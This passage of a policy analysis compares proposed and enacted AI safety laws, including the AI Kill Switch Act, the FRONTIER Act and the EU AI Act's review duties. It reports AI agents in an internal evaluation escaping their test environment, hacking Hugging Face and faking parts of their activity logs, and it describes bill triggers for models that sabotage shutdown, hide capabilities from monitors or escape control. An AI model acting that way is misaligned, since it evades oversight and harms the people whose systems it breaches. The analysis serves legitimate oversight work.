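Kaplan's defence is also an argument for regulation, because a pause harms a company much less if its competitors must pause at the same threshold. A domestic law would remove the disadvantage against rivals in the same country. But a government would not necessarily keep to a commitment more faithfully than Anthropic did, since governments also worry about competitors.

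### The dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky

The revision prompted an online exchange about whether the whole approach had failed as a route to regulation. Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum widely read by AI safety researchers, thought it had. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and argued for the new version, disagreed.

Habryka understood the central premise of if-then commitments to be that the result of a capability evaluation would trigger some part of the policy-making process. He had heard no credible proposal for how this would work in government, and after talking to many people in policy, he had the impression that no one had worked out even how to start. He thought advocates should have worked on measures that slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. He made an exception for compute thresholds, which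 he thought were the only thresholds that had ever had much chance of becoming the basis of policy.

Karnofsky answered that the direct approach had done no better. He had seen compute thresholds used to require reports, but almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. He thought the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding protections to match had changed how companies behaved. He added that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, had significant elements of this practice.

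The two were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky's examples show that company practice became part of regulation, much as he had hoped in 2024. Both instruments call for developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU Code allows a developer to go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable. But the developer itself decides whether they are, and neither instrument obliges officials to act on a particular test result. Karnofsky had conceded much of this on the day Anthropic published version 3, when he wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under certain conditions.

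Habryka's claim rests on his own conversations and is too strong if taken literally, because several bills do name a threshold and a government action. His more persuasive point is that a working link needs a test whose result officials can act on. Anthropic's experience with biology supports him, because the company could not tell after months of work whether its own model had crossed the threshold. A regulator with a 30-day deadline would be unlikely to do better. But in the case of hacking, OpenAI moved from suspicion to a firm conclusion in 25 days.

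### A Critical rating and no official consequence

AISI, a government body, later tested a capability that OpenAI had declared. It said that the success of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra against its hardest simulated network in December supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. But no one was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

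No enacted US law tied a government action to the rating, and OpenAI's August and September announcements do not mention one. AISI's role was to test the models and publish its findings.

Given these dates, it would have been hard to add a response afterwards. Suppose a law had given a regulator 30 days to review any model at the Critical level and decide whether to restrict it. A review that began on August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out the level, would have ended on September 6, three days after the public release. A review that began on September 1, when OpenAI confirmed the level, would have ended on October 1. If the law had required AISI's published result first, the review would have begun almost three months after release.

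A hacking evaluation could therefore trigger a government response, but the law would have to apply as soon as a developer could not rule out the capability. This would make Karnofsky's buffer a legal requirement. The law would also have to keep the model off the market until the review was over, because OpenAI went from its first warning to a public release in only 27 days.

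## Bills that name a trigger and a government act

When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August 2026, the House of Representatives already had two bills pending that would let a cabinet secretary restrict or shut down a frontier model. Members of Congress have since proposed others that go further. Such bills are *tripwire statutes*, which name a threshold and the government act that can follow when a model or its developer crosses it. None had become law by early December 2026. Most would allow officials to act once the threshold is crossed but wouldn't require them to.

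### A shutdown power that depends on an incident

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The bill covers an AI system if both developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at market cloud prices and the company selling access to it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Unless the department changed them, the bill would not cover a start-up that had trained a dangerous model but sold little access to it.

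Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report any of four kinds of incident:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
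- the model escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the incident involving deaths or economic damage requires harm to have occurred. The concealment provision is very broad because the bill sets no minimum for how serious the hidden capability or action must be. The closest provision in California's SB 53 applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

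If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary "may order" the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the bill does not require the Secretary to make a determination, and it sets no deadline for one. As at Cal OES, an official could read a company's report and do nothing more.

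The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for lifting one, so a company that had repaired its model would depend on the Secretary or the court to lift it.

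Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes the power as one to slow or, as a last resort, shut down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The bill's text instead requires an incident that has already happened, though it need not be catastrophic. The bill also lists graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, from slowing a model down to shutting it down, which the Secretary must consider when writing rules about what companies must be technically able to do. The power to issue orders is in a different subsection and does not cover a model that seems dangerous but has not yet caused an incident.

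Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His example is the Commerce Department's export-control directive of June 12, 2026, which took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline without a defined threshold for doing so. His bill would supply definitions, a procedure and a route to court, but the Secretary would still decide during the emergency whether to use the procedure.

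### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Six other U.S. House members, three Republicans and three Democrats, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news of an AI system breaking out of its developer's test environment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

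Most of the July text concerns transparency reports, published safety frameworks and outside audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The text also gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the commentary calls "a big stick".

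The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition contains exact numbers, but the trigger still works as a standard because an official has to predict what a model might do. A developer could therefore report every test score accurately and still not know whether its model had met the trigger.

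The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or close at hand, but the disaster itself could be some way off. Read literally, the definition would cover a model that could already attack a power grid, even if no one was planning an attack. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

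The rest of the procedure is much more exact. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The restriction takes effect |
| March 11 | The developer's last day to apply for a hearing |
| April 10 | The Secretary's last day to decide, if the developer applied on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
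| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims, so a developer could spend six weeks under restriction before it could bring any other challenge. The federal district court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

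Most of the mandatory language concerns how a restriction ends. The Secretary "may" issue an order but "shall" rescind it once the developer meets the stated conditions or the risk is gone, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. The Kill Switch Act lacks such an ending condition.

A clause near the end of the emergency section would make that section the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary of Commerce declined to act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not use an older law to restrict the model on that ground. A developer could sue to block an order like the June directive if officials had based it in substantial part on such a risk.

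The bill comes closest to a tied response in its provisions on independent verifiers. The largest developers, defined as those that had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the preceding three years, would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary "for consideration" of an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary would have no deadline for deciding.

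Trahan has since revised the bill. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. Like the other two, it would let the government block dangerous models. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill.

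### Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. The plan covered companies that trained models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

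Those numbers determine who must be tested, and exceeding them would not by itself block anything. Anthropic (2026) added that the computation needed to train a dangerous model might fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. A threshold based on compute alone could miss the most worrying new model if training it took too little compute.

Anthropic followed this with a draft bill in October. Its emergency provision covers an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and involves a judge. The same figures appear in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A judge can protect a developer from an order based on weak evidence, which is valuable when the order could take a company's main product off the market. But courts generally decide only the cases brought to them, so the judge would have nothing to rule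 on if officials never sought a restriction.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers of advanced models need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

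If officials are slow, a dangerous model stays available under the Kill Switch Act until someone orders otherwise, whereas a licensing law keeps a new model off the market until someone approves it, unless the law treats silence as approval. Licensing therefore gives the developer a strong reason to produce the evidence officials need. But harmless models have to wait too, because the law covers models for their general capability, and no one has to find a particular danger first.

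A release licence also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verifiers instead. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

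The draft also includes an emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs describes it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). This is another standard for officials to apply that isn't tied to a test score.

The bill is the only one Hashim and colleagues discuss that tries to restrict the pace of AI progress. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

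Growth in capability is hard to express as a number. On Irregular's hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 49 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the easy problems, 22 points higher on the hard ones and no higher on the "elite" ones. A limit of 30 points per generation would have stopped Astra or let it through depending on which set of problems the regulator had chosen. A limit on inputs, such as training compute, would be easier to enforce but would miss any improvement from better methods.

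The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. For comparison, 18 months before this December, OpenAI was saying publicly that its models were approaching its High level in biology, and it had not yet released a model it treated as High in hacking.

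### Bans, compute caps and a treaty

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor list is meant to make the ban apply before anyone builds a superintelligence, much as Karnofsky's buffer requires protections before a model reaches a tripwire.

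It is hard to choose traits that will appear early enough for the ban to be useful but that existing systems do not already have. In November, *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, said in a headline that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". If that reading is right, the ban would immediately prohibit existing products, and legislators would have to defend it on that basis. Even with a ban, someone would still have to judge whether a particular system had a listed trait.

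A compute cap avoids most of that judgement. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training limit is ten times California's scope threshold. The running limit covers the computing power a model uses to produce longer reasoning before answering, which a training limit misses.

A training cap can stop a dangerous model before it exists, which no test of a finished model can do. It needs no finding of danger and no decision by an official, although inspectors would still have to check that companies were counting honestly. But the cap ignores what a model can do, so it would ban a harmless model just above the limit and allow a dangerous one just below it. If training methods improved, as Anthropic expects they might, a growing number of dangerous models would fit under the same limit.

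The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a compute threshold more cautiously, to trigger audits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed it in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which also reviews earlier plans. Above the threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

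A treaty could address the complaint that a country which restrains its own companies hands the lead to another. But it would also require several governments to make a difficult judgement. The institutes would need to agree on what counts as unacceptable, and a government whose leading company faced a pause would have a strong reason to dispute the finding.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers it | What follows | Who decides | How far it binds |
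|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, concealment or loss of control | An order to restrict or shut down the model | Secretary of Homeland Security | Power to act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent risk of a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A temporary order to suspend or restrict the model | Secretary of Commerce | Power to act, but a duty to lift the order |
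| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | A block on the model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Power to act |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent threat on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Emergency intervention | Government, with a judge involved | Power to act |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet standards, or serious and immediate danger | A block on release or an emergency halt | Secretary of Commerce | Standards bind developers; officials have a power to act |
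| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | No release without approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Restriction by default |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a "precursor" trait | Prohibition | The legislature, in advance | Prohibition |
| Compute cap | Planned compute above the limit | Prohibition | The legislature or a treaty, in advance | Prohibition |
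| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk in a project above a compute threshold | A pause in development | Network of AI safety institutes | Power to act |

### What each trigger would have caught in the summer of 2026

A trigger can depend on harm, a model's behaviour or its capabilities. The Hugging Face hack and the events that followed at OpenAI show how much this choice matters.

The hack killed no one, and the agents were looking for the answers to a test, so the damage was probably far below $100 million. A law that required deaths or large losses would not have been triggered. The FRONTIER Act's trigger does not require harm to have occurred, but the Secretary would have had to conclude that OpenAI's continued use of the models created a material risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The hack could have been evidence for that conclusion, but it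 would not have proved it.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal official would probably at least have received a report of the hack, because the text counts any loss of control over a frontier model. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

The Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the hack, although its triggers seem to be the closest match. They include a model that hides its actions from monitoring, and METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said that the hack "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

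The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was still part of the test. Lieu opens his article about the bill with this hack, yet the bill might not have covered it. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary tests, because without it a company would have to report every deception its testers deliberately provoked. It could be limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

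A capability trigger could have applied before the agents escaped, if legislators had set it low enough. In February 2026, five months before the breach, OpenAI deployed a model it treated as High in hacking. A law tied to that level could have required an outside inspection of test environments before companies ran hacking evaluations on such models. A trigger at the Critical level would have come too late for the hack, because OpenAI first announced on August 7 that Astra might have reached that level. That was still early enough for the government to examine Astra before its release.

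The Kill Switch Act would not have applied at that point, because a Critical rating is not an incident. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have treated the rating as evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a verifier who reached that conclusion would have had to refer it within 72 hours. Neither would have had to treat OpenAI's rating as decisive. The MONITOR Act would have kept Astra off the market on September 3 unless the regulator had already approved it, but it would not have prevented the hack, because one of the models involved was still unreleased.

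The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have found weaknesses before OpenAI's staff used the models internally. But the evaluators might also have caused an escape, because measuring a model's hacking ability means having it hack something. Government testing therefore needs the same containment rules as company testing.

### Where the bills compel action

Six of the nine proposals in the table allow officials or safety institutes to restrict models but do not require them to. The other three are stricter because they apply without a report. Licensing blocks every covered model until it is approved, while a ban or a compute cap prohibits a category of model from the start. None of the nine clearly requires an official to take a named action when a developer reports a particular test result.

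Nearly all the firm duties that the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act place on officials apply after an official has chosen to issue an order. Homeland Security must check that the company has obeyed and must report to Congress. The Secretary of Commerce must notify Congress within three days, hold a hearing if the developer asks for one, and lift the order when the danger has passed. An official who issues no order avoids this work, so these accountability procedures slightly discourage officials from using the power.

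A power to act is useful even without a duty to use it. In August 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have helped an official who wanted to examine Astra before release, and a developer that knew the power existed might have cooperated more readily. But the bill would not have ensured that anyone made a decision before September 3. It gives a private verifier 72 hours to refer a danger to the Secretary but sets no time limit for the Secretary's answer. Adding one would close that gap without dictating the answer.

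## Duties to review and decide by a deadline

A deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to answer a verifier's referral under the FRONTIER Act would create an automatic review obligation, which requires officials to make a decision but lets them choose what to decide. Legislators who don't trust a test enough to let its score restrict a model can still require officials to decide whether to act on the result.

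A review can be triggered by an event, such as a developer's report, or held on a fixed schedule. An event-triggered review happens when there is something to decide, but only if someone reports the event. A scheduled review does not depend on a report, but if it is held every January, a model that crosses a threshold in February may not be reviewed for eleven months.

A law may require officials to review a particular model or the law itself. Reviewing the law can keep its thresholds up to date, but it won't stop a developer who is about to release a dangerous model. The EU has enacted both kinds of duty. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions but sets no deadline for reviewing incident reports.

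### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU's nearest equivalent to an event-driven review of a single model begins with a panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, so on that wording alone it could leave an alert unanswered.

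A later regulation removes some of that freedom. Under *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (Springlex, 2025), the AI Office must evaluate each alert and decide within two weeks whether to launch measures, such as requesting information or evaluating the model. If it decides against them, it closes the alert, and it can do this with every alert it receives.

The Office can also extend the two weeks by asking for more information at any time before it decides, because the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the panel sends an alert on March 1, the Office asks a question on March 14, and the answer comes on April 4, the deadline moves from March 15 to April 18. The article doesn't limit how many requests the Office can make. It also doesn't require the Office to publish or explain its decision, so the public might never learn that the Office had closed an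 alert.

Nothing obliges the panel to send an alert. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. But the Commission appointed the experts only on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so no one could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

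The panel has since held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but mentions no qualified alert. The Office can request information without an alert, but an alert would have added a duty to decide by a deadline.

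The Act is stricter about AI systems it classes as high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring. When a national authority receives a report of a serious incident involving such a system, it must take "appropriate measures" within seven days, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. The authority chooses the measures, but it must act as well as decide by the deadline.

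### Designating a model under Article 52

The AI Act also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP meets the condition. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page sets no deadline for that decision.

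This omission matters less than the missing deadline at Cal OES. A model that meets the condition counts as posing systemic risk under the Act. If the Commission never answers, the developer seems to be left with the extra duties that follow, so the developer has a reason to press for an answer.

Delay has the opposite effect for a model that falls below the compute threshold but may be just as dangerous, because the model stays outside the stricter rules unless the Commission designates it. The Commission "may" do so on its own initiative or after an alert. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

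### Reviewing the law itself

Article 112 of the AI Act sets a schedule of reviews for the European Commission. Every year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the lists of prohibited AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2, 2029, it must report on the Act as a whole. According to the Commission's *Article 112* page, it is required to propose amendments only "if necessary" or "where appropriate".

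The yearly duty does not cover the 10^25 threshold for frontier models. The Commission has explained that it can change that number itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. But the first review that must cover the whole Act, including the threshold, is due five years after the Act entered into force.

The yearly review started late. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated May 20, 2026, more than 21 months after the Act took effect, and describes itself as the first. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, because they had almost no experience applying it. One suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to create or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought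 existing EU law covered the risk well enough and marked the issue for further monitoring.

Seven weeks after that report, the EU did add to the list. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate package of amendments, banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had used the wrong process instead of the one Article 112 already provided. A review does not oblige legislators to amend a law, and they can do so without waiting for one.

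California gives its Department of Technology a narrower duty. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires it to consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. The department must send its recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on them.

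The three definitions determine whom the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face hack did not meet, according to the Cal OES official. SB 53's only compulsory review of definitions therefore omits the most obvious gap to appear in the law's first year.

### Why updating gets left out

In April 2025, before California had settled on this procedure, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI warned in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that the state's AI laws might contain no updating mechanism. They called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and predicted that legislators would probably leave it out unless someone championed it. Their example was SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The figures in its final draft could be updated only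 for inflation.

They gave three reasons for resistance. Companies fear sudden changes in what they must do, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the expertise needed. As remedies, they proposed reviews at predictable intervals, a clause stating which models the law is meant to reach, and a competent agency with the money and data to make changes.

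SB 53 partly supports the prediction. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, one of several changes made in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The definition can still be updated, but only if the legislature passes another law.

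A fixed compute threshold can become outdated quickly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many four years later.

An outdated response threshold can do more damage, because it determines when the government acts. If a law restricted any model that completed AISI's test on a weakly defended network, it would have applied to only one model in April 2026. By now it would probably apply to most new frontier models, including some whose developers had installed good protections. Officials would then have to restrict them all or find ways around the law. A legislature that ties a response to a test therefore needs to let an agency replace the test and set a deadline for the agency to consider doing so.

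### Deadlines under the Endangered Species Act

A deadline, published reasons, a right to sue and a default outcome if officials do not decide can each make a review harder to avoid. The US Endangered Species Act has the first three, but agencies have a long record of missing its deadlines.

Anyone can petition the government to protect a species under the Act. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most petitions, must decide within 90 days of receiving one, "to the maximum extent practicable," whether it contains substantial evidence. If it does, the service must review the species and publish a finding within 12 months of receiving the petition. If the service finds that protection is warranted, it proposes a rule and normally has another year to make it final.

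The service can also find that protection is "warranted but precluded" by more urgent work. It must then reconsider the species every year, but the species remains unprotected in the meantime.

If the service misses the January 2028 deadline, the petitioner can give 60 days' notice and sue. A court can order the service to decide by a certain date but can't dictate the decision. It can also make the government pay the petitioner's legal costs. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that a shortage of money did not excuse the government from a fixed deadline in the Act.

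Even so, the government has missed these deadlines for decades. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald calculated in 2016 that species listed over the previous four decades had waited a median of about 12 years, although the statutory steps add up to roughly two years. Lawsuits did produce decisions, and in a 2011 settlement with environmental groups, the service agreed to decide on more than 250 waiting species by 2016. But lawsuits also determined which work the service did first. In late 2000, it announced that court-ordered work on protected habitat would use up nearly all its listing budget for the year, leaving almost nothing for listing new species.

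A right to sue is too slow on its own for AI. OpenAI took 27 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a public release, less than half the notice period for a lawsuit over a species. A default works immediately, and EU law already uses one for delegated acts, including any that changes the compute threshold. Under the Digital Omnibus text, these acts take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

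### A model clause and an understaffed regulator

A review duty for frontier AI could combine all four features in three sentences:

> If a developer reports that it cannot rule out that a frontier model has a capability listed in Schedule 1, the Agency shall decide within 30 days of the report whether to restrict the model. Within the same period, the Agency shall publish its decision, with reasons that address the test results and the safeguards. The developer shall not release the model until the Agency publishes that decision or, if the 30 days pass without one, until an accredited laboratory confirms that the safeguards block the capability. A person harmed by a late decision may ask a court to order the Agency to decide within 14 days.

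Suppose the agency has four qualified reviewers, and a proper review takes all four of them 20 working days, which is nearly the whole 30-day period. If three developers report in the same week, then by day 30 the agency will have published one decision and barely started the other two reviews.

With only a deadline, the other two developers could release their models on day 31, or sooner. Under the clause, both models stay off the market until a laboratory confirms the safeguards. The staff shortage then delays the developers instead of exposing the public to unexamined models, which gives the industry a reason to support a larger budget for the agency. If there are too few accredited laboratories, though, developers will have to wait for those instead.

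The agency could also meet every deadline by doing the work badly. It could issue three short decisions allowing release, each with a paragraph on the tests and a paragraph on the safeguards, and comply with the clause on paper. These decisions would allow the models to be released sooner than if the agency gave no answer, so an overworked agency under pressure from developers would find a hasty approval easier than not answering. A court might strike down such a decision for poor reasoning, but probably after the release. The legislature could reduce the temptation by letting the agency extend the period once, with the hold still in force, and charge developers for outside reviewers.

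The clause does not pause internal use during the review, because the developer needs to run the model to test its safeguards. It would therefore not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which began in an internal evaluation.

The agency would also depend on developers to start the process, but a 30-day delay gives them a reason not to, and four busy reviewers are unlikely to notice a missing report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 several civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. A review on a fixed schedule could help. If the agency also had to retest one randomly chosen unreported model every six months, developers could not count on a favourable result going unchecked.

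## What enacted laws do with a report, and why they stop there

American states that regulate frontier AI can penalize a developer for hiding a dangerous test result, but their laws don't require officials to restrict the model if the developer reports the result honestly. Officials in the European Union and South Korea have stronger powers but don't have to use them. The laws in California, the European Union and South Korea are in force, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

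### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes most of its mandatory duties on companies. Cal OES "shall" review developers' incident reports, but it "may" decide whether to pass them on and whether to review reports from the public. Before passing on a report, it "shall strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

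Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. An official could learn from a summary that an unreleased model had become dangerous. The office must keep the summaries confidential, but it is required to review only incident reports.

The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in every 26 minutes. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or violates its own safety framework.

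Liability for breaking a framework creates a weak link between a threshold and a consequence. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model above a certain capability, releasing one anyway breaks the law, and the Attorney General can ask a court to penalise the company. But the company can change its framework. After a material change, the statute requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and stay within the law.

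Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that put New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in its final form. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* adds that the office will enforce some of the duties on large developers and can accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that large developers will pay assessments to fund this oversight.

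An office with its own income could do far more with a report than Cal OES can, but none of these powers requires it to restrict a model after an alarming report. The final deal also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Neither of the other states requires such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must report incidents to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency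 Management Agency within 72 hours (Particle News, *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*).

The auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it. An auditor could therefore correctly certify a company whose framework had allowed it to release a dangerous model, so these audits fall short of the independent check that a tied response needs. If an audit did uncover a violation, the Attorney General would decide whether to seek a penalty.

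### Stronger powers in Europe and South Korea

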